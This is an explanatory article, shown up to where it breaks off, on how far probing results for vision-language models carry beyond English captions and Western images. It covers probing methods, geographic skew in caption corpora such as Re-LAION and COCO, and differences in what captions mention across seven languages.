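# Do probing results for vision-language models hold beyond English captions and Western images?

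## What probing shows and how the test data limit it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. People use VLMs to search photo collections, caption pictures and answer questions about them. A VLM learns from an image-caption corpus, a collection of images each paired with a text that describes or accompanies it, and stores what it learns in millions or billions of numerical weights that no one can interpret by inspection. Researchers therefore run experiments on trained models, called probing, to find out whether a model represents, for example, how many animals a photograph shows or who is chasing whom. Most of these experiments use English captions and Western photographs, which in most of this literature means photographs from North America or Europe. How well the findings apply to other languages and places depends on what each method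 can show and on the data behind it.

In a dual encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP or Google's SigLIP, one network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another turns the text into a vector of the same length. The model then compares the two vectors to produce a similarity score, which is useful for image search and for sorting pictures into named categories. A generative VLM reads an image and a prompt and writes text. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common way to build one, which is to connect a vision encoder (often CLIP's own) to a large language model through a small bridge module and train the bridge on image-text pairs. A generative VLM that reuses a dual encoder's vision network can therefore inherit the dual encoder's gaps.

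### Four kinds of evidence

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer produces while it processes an input. They collect activations for labelled inputs, say photographs marked as showing one animal or several, and fit

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned parameters and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. The model itself stays frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes such probes as a measure of linear separability: whether a flat boundary in the space of activations divides one class from the other.

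A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have picked up something that is only correlated with the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this with text classifiers that did not use a particular concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the feature the classifiers used, a probe for it scored about 50%, as it should. As the researchers raised the correlation in the data, the probe's accuracy rose, although the concept's own feature was still missing from the representation. A common safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and report the gap between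 the two accuracies, since a probe that does well on random labels is memorising.

A failed probe is harder to interpret. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes detect only what a model encodes linearly, and Barez and colleagues say that low accuracy cannot support the conclusion that "the property is not encoded". *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every probe anyone tries fails, that is strong, though defeasible, evidence that the property is absent. The two positions are compatible because one failed linear probe is only weak evidence of absence, and the evidence grows stronger as many different probes fail.

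A behavioural probe tests a model's outputs without examining its internals. It usually uses minimal pairs, which are two captions or two images that differ in one controlled detail, such as whether a cat plays with a pocket knife *on* or *underneath* a table. If a model scores the true caption higher far more often than the 50% expected from guessing, it can tell such pairs apart, but it may not be using the image. The false caption may be odd English, which a model could reject from the text alone. Failure shows that the outputs do not separate the pair in that task, but the information may still be inside the model, and a different task may reveal it.

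Activation patching tests whether a model's internal activations affect its output. The researcher runs a model on a photograph of two dogs and again on one of three, copies the activations of a chosen layer from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer moves from "two" towards "three". The size of the effect is the difference between the normal and patched runs on a score such as the margin by which the model prefers the right answer. A clear shift shows that the copied activations influence the output on those inputs, which a linear probe alone cannot show. The absence of a shift is ambiguous. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites evidence that normally dormant backup components can take over when a researcher disables a component, which makes an important component look idle. The paper also warns that patching a few directions within the activations,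 instead of a whole component, can make an unimportant part look important.

Ablation means switching off part of a model, by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see what it was needed for. A researcher can also ablate a single direction $w$ that a linear probe has found, by subtracting each activation vector's component along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}}\, w$$

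If performance drops, the model relied on something that lay along that direction, provided the subtraction did not damage anything else. If performance holds, the model may not have used the information, or it may contain a second copy. Models do not always use the information that probes can decode. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment by Elazar and colleagues in which removing grammatical properties that probes could decode very well did not necessarily cause a large drop in a language model's performance on its own task.

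### The premise about the dataset

In Belinkov's notation, a probe's score depends on four things: the probe, the model, the dataset the model learned from, and the dataset on which researchers train and test the probe. The conclusion that people draw from the score usually keeps only the model. Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. On dataset D, a probe predicts property P from the model's activations, well above its controls.
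2. D stands for all the inputs that the claim covers.
3. Therefore the model represents P.

Authors seldom state line 2. Patching and ablation need it as well, since an effect measured on D is an effect on D.

What a neuron appears to represent can depend on the test data, even within English. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed 624,712 sentences from four English text collections to BERT, a widely used language model, and looked at which sentences activated single neurons most. In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to sentences about the meaning of songs, so anyone who tested only that collection would have reported a neuron for song titles. In a set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences opened with dates and reported historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases,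 pockets and coats. Across the four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Part of the problem may be the method of looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues is unreliable on any dataset. A linear probe is less exposed to that problem because it also learns from negative examples. But Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how word frequencies change across the whole range of a neuron's activation. The word became steadily more or less common as activation increased for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both. They attribute this to directions that have a meaning only in the region of the model's internal space where one dataset lies. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's vectors which dataset a sentence came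 from. Probes have a similar weakness. *Representation in large language models* discusses work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true failed on negated statements.

If Quora and Wikipedia text are far enough apart to cause problems, English and Swahili may well be too. A change of language is the most obvious way for line 2 to fail. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can identify a caption's language from its vector with over 99% accuracy in two multilingual dual encoders, so captions in different languages have distinguishable vectors. Model behaviour also differs by language. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) reports substantially lower accuracy for lower-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training.

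Image origin, the country or region where a photograph was taken, also limits what probing can show. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "wedding" on photographs in which nearly every bride wears white. The probe may have learned to detect a white dress beside a dark suit, and test photographs from the same places won't reveal the mistake. Translating the labels into other languages wouldn't help, because the photographs would stay the same.

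The premise can also fail because communities have different conventions for which answer is correct. If a photograph shows a woman leaning out of a window one storey above the street, the caption "A woman on the first floor" is true in British English and false in American English. Whether a model's answer is marked correct therefore depends on who wrote the answer key. Reusing a dataset's key unchanged for another community will mark some correct answers as errors, and a probe trained on those labels will learn the first community's convention.

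These are all faults of a test set, the data researchers use to examine a model. Bias in the training corpus, the data the model learned from, is a separate matter. Training corpora lean towards English text and Western photographs, which gives researchers reason to expect different results elsewhere. They still have to test this, because a model may generalise better than its training data suggests. A skewed test set limits what they can conclude, however the model was trained. If they test a model only in English, they learn only about its English, even if it was trained on equal amounts of text in fifty languages. They can also get good evidence about Swahili from a model trained almost entirely on English, provided the Swahili test data is good.

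### Transfer and retrained probes

Linear probes can help explain why a result does not carry over. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher trains a probe on English captions to tell whether a caption mentions one animal or several. It scores 88% on new English captions, where guessing would score 50%, but the same probe scores only 55% on Swahili captions. This is a transfer probe, a probe trained on one group's data and applied to another's. She then trains a new probe on Swahili captions, called a retrained probe, and it scores 85%. The model therefore represents number in Swahili but encodes it differently than in English. With only the transfer score, she might have reported that the model does not represent number in Swahili.

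A model can encode the same distinction differently in two languages in at least two ways. A linear probe for two classes consists of a direction and a threshold. Suppose English captions about one animal have values near 2 along the probe's direction and captions about several have values near 4, so the threshold is 3. If the model shifts every Swahili caption by 2 along that direction, the Swahili values are near 4 and 6, and the probe labels nearly everything plural. Moving the threshold to 5 fixes this because the direction still separates singular from plural. In the second case, the Swahili distinction lies along a different direction, and no threshold will make the English probe work. Subtracting each language's average vector before applying the English probe is a simple way to distinguish the two cases, as long as both caption sets contain the same mix of singulars and plurals.

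If the retrained probe had also scored 55%, the problem could have been the model or the data, which might have had bad translations, wrong labels or too few examples. The 85% score needs the same controls in Swahili that the 88% score needed in English. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Like the transfer probe, the model's later layers are not retrained for Swahili. If those layers depend on the English direction, the Swahili activations may encode number in a form the model cannot use. Patching or ablation on Swahili inputs could settle that. The whole procedure also works for images, with a probe trained on photographs from Ohio and applied to photographs from Lagos.

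### How English tests became the norm

Researchers build each new test from parts of older ones, largely because probes need labelled data and labels are expensive. Belinkov observed in 2021 that probing work has to use existing annotated datasets, which are often in English. Lin and colleagues still name the need for labelled data as the main drawback of linear probing.

In *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) introduced SVO-Probes, an early and influential behavioural test of whether VLMs distinguish verbs or rely on nouns. They extracted subject-verb-object triplets from Conceptual Captions, a corpus of about three million images with captions scraped from the web, and found photographs for them through Google's image search. Paid annotators checked the photographs, wrote a sentence for each and confirmed that the mismatched ones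 did not fit. For example, a sentence about a girl sitting on grass might be paired with one photograph that fits and another of a girl lying on grass. The set contains more than 48,000 image-sentence pairs covering 421 verbs. According to a footnote, "sentences" means English sentences throughout the paper.

The models were of an older type than CLIP's successors. They mix image and text and output a judgement on whether the two match. The base model averaged 60.8% on pairs that tested verbs, 67.0% on subjects and 73.4% on objects. On the verb pairs, it scored 93.8% when image and text matched but 27.8% when they did not, so it wrongly accepted most mismatched pairs. Hendricks and Nematzadeh deliberately chose words that were frequent in the training corpus, because they wanted to test what the model had learned rather than how well it generalised. This makes the poor result more telling,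 since the model failed even on familiar words. It also means that a good result would not have shown how well the model handles data unlike its training corpus.

Three years later, *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (Beňová, Košecká and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same verbs. Its method, guided masking, hides the verb in a true caption and checks whether the model's five most probable guesses include it. Four models of the same older type succeeded about 74% of the time, compared with 36.1% for BERT, which has no access to the image. When the researchers blanked out the whole image, the same four models still scored 60% to 63%. Seeing the image therefore added 11 to 15 percentage points, and familiarity with the style of captions accounted for most of the rest. This is evidence that the models connect verbs to images, but it is a good deal weaker than the 74%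 score suggests.

The contrast with the older method is also smaller than it looks. Beňová and colleagues reran the matching test and report a score of 46.3% for one model, ViLBERT, which they describe as below random guessing. But they averaged over all pairs, and mismatched pairs outnumber matching ones by about two to one. Weighting matching and mismatched pairs equally, as the 2021 study did, raises the score to 58%. The remaining dispute is about method, and because both sides rely on one set of English captions, their evidence doesn't cover verbs in any other language. Beňová and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that their data are in English and have North American and Western European biases.

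*VALSE*, also from 2021 (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues), tests more properties than earlier work but does not draw its images from a wider range of places. Its six tests cover existence, plurality, counting, spatial relations, actions and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). Each item pairs an image with a true caption and a "foil", the same caption with one word or phrase changed so that it no longer fits. Five of the six tests use images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with English captions that Microsoft researchers published in 2014. Three annotators checked every item, and it was kept only if at least two of them picked the true caption and rejected the foil.

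The best of the five VLMs chose the true caption 95.6% of the time on existence but only 67.7% on spatial relations. Parcalabescu and colleagues also tested two language models that could not see the images. These scored 77.2% and 75.0% on spatial relations, ahead of every VLM, evidently because the foils (the false captions) were less plausible as English. The result of this check does not carry over to other languages, because a foil that sounds natural in English may sound absurd in Turkish, or the reverse. Anyone who translates the test has to run the text-only comparison again in each language. All these scores come from 2021 models and are no guide to current ones. Researchers kept building on COCO and English after those models were superseded, although Parcalabescu and colleagues planned to add more varied language and images.

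### A practical stake: image description for blind users

Blind people already rely on VLMs to describe their surroundings and cannot easily check the descriptions. In *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024) surveyed 60 people with visual impairments about cultural information in image descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated its helpfulness 4.1 and its importance 3.9. The researchers also asked 165 annotators to find images related to their own cultures in VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken by blind people, and to improve the captions where they could. More than 96% of the annotators proposed a change. The filtered set contains 324 images from 60 cultures.

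The two strongest of the six models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced captions that human judges accepted as accurate more than 90% of the time. The judges still preferred the human captions with cultural detail to those of any model. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the ranking may not hold today, but gaps in the reference captions would affect tests of newer models too. The models confused Bahraini, Jordanian and Egyptian banknotes, and Karamolegkou and colleagues found that the original VizWiz captions identify American and Australian money but not Japanese or Arabic money. A model that calls a Jordanian note "a banknote" is therefore correct according to those captions, even though the person holding the note still doesn't know which currency it is.

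## Where the images in three large caption corpora come from

Image files in web-scale training corpora usually lack location data, and web addresses are a poor guide to where a photograph was taken, so anyone measuring how Western these corpora are must rely mainly on the captions. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Images Come From?* for three English corpora commonly used to train models on images and text. Re-LAION2B-en is the English part of a cleaned release of LAION-5B, the public collection used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. DataComp1B, like Re-LAION, draws on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. CC12M is a smaller set of about 12 million image-caption pairs that Google collected with its own crawler.

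The researchers chose 20 everyday entities, including houses, kitchens, roads, beaches, wedding dresses and flags, and sampled up to a million image-caption pairs per entity from each corpus. They left out broad categories such as food and festivals because these take different forms in different cultures. Their figures therefore show how often a corpus includes a Nigerian kitchen, for example, but not how well it covers Nigerian dishes.

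### From caption to country

Assigning a caption to a country can be hard because its words may be ambiguous. "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal, and "Cambridge" may be in England or Massachusetts. Basu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, in a three-step process. The model first extracts the place name from the caption, if there is one. A search of GeoNames, a directory of place names and their countries, then returns the ten closest matches. Given the caption and those matches, the model predicts a country or responds that it can't infer one.

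They measured precision, the share of predicted countries that are correct, and recall, the share of captions with a known country where the method finds that country. On 5,000 LAION captions they labelled by hand, precision was 0.91 and recall was 0.93. For a second test, they inserted the name of each of the roughly 57,000 GeoNames places with at least 10,000 inhabitants into a real caption. Precision was 0.97 and recall was 0.91. A third test used 1,665 Wikipedia sentences that mention cities in ten low-GDP countries, including Botswana, Tajikistan and Yemen, and gave a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.91.

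The Wikipedia test matters most for the study's conclusions, because a method that missed more towns in Botswana than in Ohio would make Africa look rarer than it is. Recall was 0.91 for the poorer countries and 0.93 for ordinary web captions, so such errors can explain only a small part of the gaps reported below. However, Wikipedia sentences are tidier than web captions and probably easier to parse.

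The pipeline also has to check the image, because a caption containing "house" may accompany a portrait of the people who live there. For each entity, three crowd workers judged whether it was visible in about 600 images, and the researchers used these labels to train a simple classifier on CLIP's image features. The classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.88, against 0.69 for CLIP without this training.

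This filter is similar to a linear probe, and the researchers tested whether it transfers to new countries by excluding images from China, Chile, New Zealand, the Philippines and Spain from its training data. Its average F1 score over the 20 entities was 0.88 both on countries it had seen and on those five. Scores fell for some entities (from 0.93 to 0.75 for toilets), but with only about 100 test images per entity, individual scores are noisy. The result is encouraging for probes on CLIP features, but a major caveat is that the training images were deliberately drawn from a range of world regions and income groups. A probe trained only on American photographs might not transfer as well.

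### Which countries the captions name

Across the three English corpora, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the samples whose captions name a place. Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's population, accounts for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. Fifteen countries make up 77.2% of such samples in Re-LAION, 74.0% in DataComp1B and 70.8% in CC12M, and 12 of those 15 are the same in all three. Switching from one of these corpora to another therefore does little to widen the range of places.

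Basu and colleagues also sampled Spanish, Japanese, Greek and Hindi captions from the multilingual part of Re-LAION and translated them into English before running the pipeline. The table gives the percentage of located captions from each continent, averaged over entities.

| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp1B | CC12M | Re-LAION, Spanish | Re-LAION, Japanese | Re-LAION, Greek | Re-LAION, Hindi |
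|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 20.2 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 70.4 | 21.6 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

South America's share rises to 26.4% among images with Spanish captions, so a developer who keeps only English text also discards many of the photographs from that continent. This is one way English-only filtering could affect a model. Africa's share barely rises in any of the four languages. None of them is a major language there, and the study includes no African language, so it can't show whether Swahili or Hausa captions would raise Africa's share as Spanish captions raise South America's. The languages also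 differ in what their captions mention.

Each continent's share also varies widely between entities. In English Re-LAION, Europe supplies 60.8% of the located houses, North America 68.8% of the valleys and Asia 39.6% of the jewellery. Kitchens are among the most unevenly distributed, with 1.7% from Africa and 0.2% from South America. The researchers' sample had 30,818 kitchens from the United States and 144 from Morocco. Using Africa's average share of 3.7% to estimate its share of kitchens would give a figure about twice the true one.

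Countries with larger economies tend to appear more often in the captions. The correlation between a country's frequency and its total GDP is 0.84 in Re-LAION, 0.81 in DataComp1B and 0.82 in CC12M, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In Re-LAION, frequency correlates much less with population (0.26), GDP per person (0.22) and the number of internet users (0.34). Houses are an exception, with a correlation of only 0.28 with GDP.

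The study doesn't establish why GDP is such a strong predictor. Commerce is a plausible reason, since many captions come from advertisements and larger economies have more businesses with photographs to put online. The researchers' examples include ads for a kitchen countertop supplier in Calgary and a car with a driver for hire in Vadodara.

To check whether the unequal shares reflect the real distribution of things like kitchens and roads, Basu and colleagues compared the captions for eight entities with outside statistics. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the captions was less than two thirds of its real-world share. On average, 33.8% of countries are underrepresented in Re-LAION. Some of the baselines are weak. The researchers used motor vehicles per capita for cars and average elevation for mountains, and neither measures how many cars or mountains a country has.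 The comparison for houses is sounder because it uses the number of households, and it shows 47.5% of countries as underrepresented.

### Why more images need not mean more variety

A country can appear often and still appear in only one guise. To measure this, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a collection effectively contains. They compared every pair of images by their CLIP features, put the similarities in a matrix, divided it by the number of images and calculated

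$$\text{diversity} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the matrix's eigenvalues. If all the images are identical, the score is 1. If no image resembles any other, the score equals the number of images.

Re-LAION has 715 located photographs of roads in Norway and only 274 of roads in Mexico, but the Mexican set is more diverse, scoring 14.0 against 8.8. Most of the Norwegian pictures show a road through a landscape, with captions about mountains, views and bridges. The Mexican pictures include people and vehicles, and their captions also mention police and migrants. Across all countries, frequency and image diversity have an average rank correlation of 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp1B, so countries with more images usually have more varied ones, though there are many exceptions.

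A count of images per country is therefore only a rough guide to what a probed model could have learned. Greater variety doesn't guarantee a fair portrayal either, since some of Mexico's variety seems to come from news coverage of crime and migration. The score also relies on CLIP's features, so it would understate the variety of any country whose scenes CLIP distinguishes poorly.

### Captions that name no place

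These shares cover only captions in which the pipeline found a usable place name. It found none in 55.1% of the Re-LAION captions, 57.6% in DataComp1B, 58.0% in CC12M and 60.3% in the other languages. In Re-LAION, the proportion with no usable place name is 12.8% for islands and 19.8% for flags, but 83.0% for kitchens and 87.9% for toilets. This leaves the least evidence for home interiors, where objects and their surroundings differ a great deal between countries.

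A continent's true share of a corpus is

$$\text{overall share} = (1-u)\,s + u\,t$$

where $u$ is the fraction of captions without a place, $s$ is the continent's share of the located captions and $t$ is its share of the rest, which no one knows. For Africa in Re-LAION, $s$ is 3.7% and $u$ is 0.551. To bring Africa's overall share up to 18%, roughly its share of the world's population, about 30% of the unlocated images would have to come from Africa, eight times its share of the located ones. That is very unlikely. People may well be less inclined to name a country when their readers live there, in which case the unlocated captions could be even more American than the located ones. The finding that Africa is scarce is therefore fairly safe, but 3.8% is not a reliable estimate of its share of all images.

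A place name in a caption is also weak evidence of where the image was taken. One of Basu and colleagues' example located captions advertises a wooden-framed American flag, and the pipeline would count that image towards the United States wherever it was taken. The countertop supplier in Calgary may have used a stock photograph of a kitchen in another country.

Estimating the location from the image itself might avoid the problem, but Basu and colleagues found no reliable way to validate such estimates on web data. They tried GeoCLIP, a model that predicts coordinates from a photograph, and its predictions matched the country in the caption for only 20% of kitchens. Some of the mismatches could come from errors in the captions, since GeoCLIP was checked against them.

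Location tags on photographs provide a partial check. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 4.2 million images with reliable location data from YFCC100M, a collection of photographs that people published on Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Asia has 12.1% of them, South America 4.2%, Oceania 3.2% and Africa 1.6%, which leaves nearly 80% for North America and Europe. YFCC100M has different users from Re-LAION, so the percentages may differ, but African photographs are scarce here too, and these locations don't come from captions.

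A photograph's location, even when correct, doesn't show whether a local or a visitor took it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) used *REVISE*, a tool for finding bias in image datasets, to estimate that visitors took most of the YFCC100M photographs in about 47% of the countries represented, especially in developing regions. They inferred this from the language and content of the tags, which they call an imperfect proxy. Using the tool, they found no notable visual differences between the locals' and the tourists' photographs.

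### Other counts of caption corpora

Two other audits that count countries in captions rank them differently from Basu and colleagues. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) covers an earlier LAION release of about 400 million pairs. It ranks China first with 1.78 million images, ahead of France (1.71 million), the United States (1.67 million) and India (1.59 million). The United Kingdom ranks eleventh.

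Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Girrbach and colleagues searched for country names, adjectives such as "French" and common synonyms such as "Holland", but not cities, so a listing for a house in Rochester counts towards the United Kingdom in the newer study and towards no country in theirs. Captions about the United States and the United Kingdom often name only a town or state, while "French" also matches French doors. When Girrbach and colleagues counted only images that show a person, the United States moved up to first place and China dropped to fourth, which would make sense if many of the "China" captions describe products. They also counted captions on every subject, while the newer study counted only those about 20 entities.

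In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted places again in two of the same corpora, DataComp1B and CC12M, using a fixed list of 3,413 place names, only 294 of them cities. The United States accounted for 13.55% of located captions in DataComp1B and 9.99% in CC12M, where Iceland came first with 10.24%. They suspect that Iceland's rank reflects quirks in how Google collected CC12M, or clusters of repeated content. Their sample also seems to have been small, since it had only two located captions each for Denmark and Iran in CC12M. They state that they measured references to places in the text, not where photographers took the pictures.

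The United States' exact share therefore depends heavily on how a study handles cities, but the broader regional pattern varies less between studies. Europe, North America and Oceania together receive 61% to 77% of located captions in the five corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, and 72% to 78% in the three that Basu and colleagues examined. Girrbach and colleagues likewise found Africa, South America and Southeast Asia underrepresented relative to their populations.

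The link with GDP also holds when the method changes, with an average rank correlation of 0.78 across the five corpora. Nayeem and Rafiei then compared English Wikipedia captions with a balanced sample in French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The United States' share fell from 20.0% to 8.5%, but the ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of the located captions, so adding languages from rich countries changed which rich countries appeared.

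None of these counts measures what a model learned from the data. Girrbach and colleagues came closest to measuring this, but for gender. For thousands of social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they compared how often the word appeared with images of women or men in LAION-400M and how strongly a CLIP model trained on that corpus associated the word with each gender. A straight line fitted to the data explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's bias. The model and training corpus were the same throughout, but the figure varied with the photographs used to test the model and was highest for images from LAION-400M itself. They also tried this for race and ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words co-occurred with people who weren't white. They did not try it for countries.

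### ImageNet, Open Images and COCO

Before today's caption corpora existed, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, examined where the images came from in ImageNet and Open Images, two labelled collections that researchers used to train and test image classifiers. They could identify a location for only about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. More than 32% of those came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. Only 1% came from China and 2% from India. They could locate a smaller fraction of the images in ImageNet, and about 45% of those came from the United States.

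They also asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour.

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, added COCO to the comparison. They retrieved the locations of the datasets' Flickr images and drew density maps, which show that all three datasets undersample Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia. They attribute part of this to language. Dataset builders usually searched the web for images matching a list of English words, so they missed photographs tagged in other languages. When DeVries and colleagues ran the same Flickr searches in English and Hindi, the results were visibly different.

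They then tested six recognition systems on photographs of household items from 54 countries. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for items from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Those systems are long out of date, but the datasets are still in use.

COCO matters most here because many probing tests, including most of VALSE, take their photographs from it. No one has published a full breakdown of its images by country. The closest figures come from Wang and colleagues, who combined location data for a subset of the images with labels for the skin tone of the people shown. In that subset, 85.5% of the images of lighter-skinned people and 58.2% of the images of darker-skinned people came from North America and Europe. So even if a probe works equally well for both groups in COCO, most of the images of darker-skinned people it was tested on are probably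 from North America or Europe.

A model trained on Re-LAION may represent Moroccan kitchens poorly because the dataset contains too few images of them. A test built from COCO is unlikely to reveal this, because COCO also undersamples Africa.

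## How image captions differ between seven languages

Even if a corpus drew its photographs evenly from every country, its captions would still depend on who wrote them. People describing a picture choose what to mention, and speakers of different languages may tend to choose differently. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* by comparing captions of the same images in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

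Their human-written captions come from *Crossmodal-3600* (XM3600; Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022), which contains 3,600 photographs and 261,375 captions in 36 languages. For nearly every language, Thapliyal and colleagues used GPS data to pick 100 photographs from places where people speak it.

Bilingual annotators wrote the captions in their own languages rather than translating English ones, because translations tend to keep the word choices of the original. To learn the style, they first rated machine-written English captions for a batch of 15 images. They then captioned the same images with the English hidden. All annotators were asked to imagine describing the image to a visually impaired friend. These shared instructions make the languages easier to compare, but the English examples may have made all the captions more like English ones. If so, the differences between languages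 are larger than the dataset shows.

### Counting what captions mention

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 translate every caption into English, because good parsing tools exist for only a few languages. Another language model then turned each caption into a scene graph, a list of the objects the caption mentions, their attributes and the relations between them. "A silver car in a showroom" contains two objects (car and showroom), one attribute (silver) and one relation (in).

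Two English speakers also describe the same picture differently, so the fair comparison is between several captions in one language and equally many in different languages. If $O(c)$ is the set of objects in caption $c$, the researchers compared the sizes of sets such as

$$O(c^{\text{en}}_1)\cup O(c^{\text{en}}_2)\cup O(c^{\text{en}}_3) \quad\text{and}\quad O(c^{\text{en}}_1)\cup O(c^{\text{fr}}_1)\cup O(c^{\text{zh}}_1)$$

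An object that several captions mention counts only once, so the second set will tend to be larger if captions in different languages overlap less than captions in the same language do.

The multilingual sets had an average of 4.35 objects, 46.0% more than the monolingual average of 2.98. The multilingual sets also had 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes. The monolingual figures are averages across all seven languages, not English alone.

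These gains are probably overstated. XM3600 has exactly two English captions per image, so it can't provide a set of three, and the same is true of Russian and Japanese. Ye and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this. If they compared two captions in one language with three in different languages, some of the gain comes from the extra caption. The gain also varies by language. They give separate figures for three combinations, none of which includes Japanese or Korean, and each has only about 30% more objects than the average of its own three languages.

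The researchers repeated the comparison on captions generated by LLaVA, an open generative VLM, and Vertex, a commercial Google service, with three captions per language. They also had ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan caption 30 images.

| Captions | More objects | More relations | More attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XM3600, written by people | 46.0% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
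| LLaVA and Vertex, averaged | 21.9% | 18.8% | 20.1% |
| Small study, English and Japanese | 8.4% | 7.7% | 6.5% |

The 20.1% figure for attributes seems to come from an arithmetic error. The seven Vertex scores average 1.69, not the 1.98 in the paper's table, and correcting this raises the figure to about 30%. All the gains are positive, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The small study is the most direct test with human captions and found the smallest gains, but it covers only two languages and 30 images.

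The AI systems could have made up some of the additional objects. To check, Ye and colleagues counted only objects listed in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed human annotations. Vertex captions in English, French and Chinese still covered 23.9% more of the listed objects than three English captions did.

### Training on one language's captions

If captions differ systematically between languages, a model trained on one language's captions should learn what its speakers tend to mention. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned seven versions of GIT, a captioning model, each on one language's captions for 1,800 XM3600 images. All the captions were translated into English. They fine-tuned an eighth version on a mixture of captions from the seven languages. They then scored each version's captions for the other 1,800 images with SPICE, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a caption's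 objects, attributes and relations match those in human captions.

For six of the seven languages, the version trained on that language's captions did best. On captions translated from Japanese, for example, the Japanese version scored 0.154 and the English version 0.129. Chinese was the exception: the Chinese version scored 0.124, the French one 0.130 and the mixture 0.131. On Vertex captions, all seven versions did best on their own language. The paper also reports the same result with LLaVA captions, but the numbers in that table are identical to the Vertex ones, so it adds no evidence.

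Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, measured what a model loses when it learns from translated English captions. They trained a multilingual version of CLIP to match COCO photographs with Japanese captions and scored it by mean recall, which averages how often the right match appears among the top 1, 5 and 10 results. The model scored 38.5 when trained on English captions machine-translated into Japanese and 44.7 when trained on captions by Japanese speakers.

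Poor translation could account for some of that gap. To address differences in content, the researchers gave a language model each image and had it rewrite the English caption before translation, using a Japanese speaker's description of a similar image as an example. Adding these rewrites to the training data raised the score to 41.2. Adding varied rewrites made without a Japanese example raised it to 40.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from greater variety, and only 0.8 points came from imitating Japanese speakers.

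### What caption-derived labels miss

Captions are a convenient source of labels for probing. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents mountains can label every image whose caption mentions a mountain as positive and all the others as negative. But a caption may not mention a mountain that the image shows, so some of the negative labels may be wrong.

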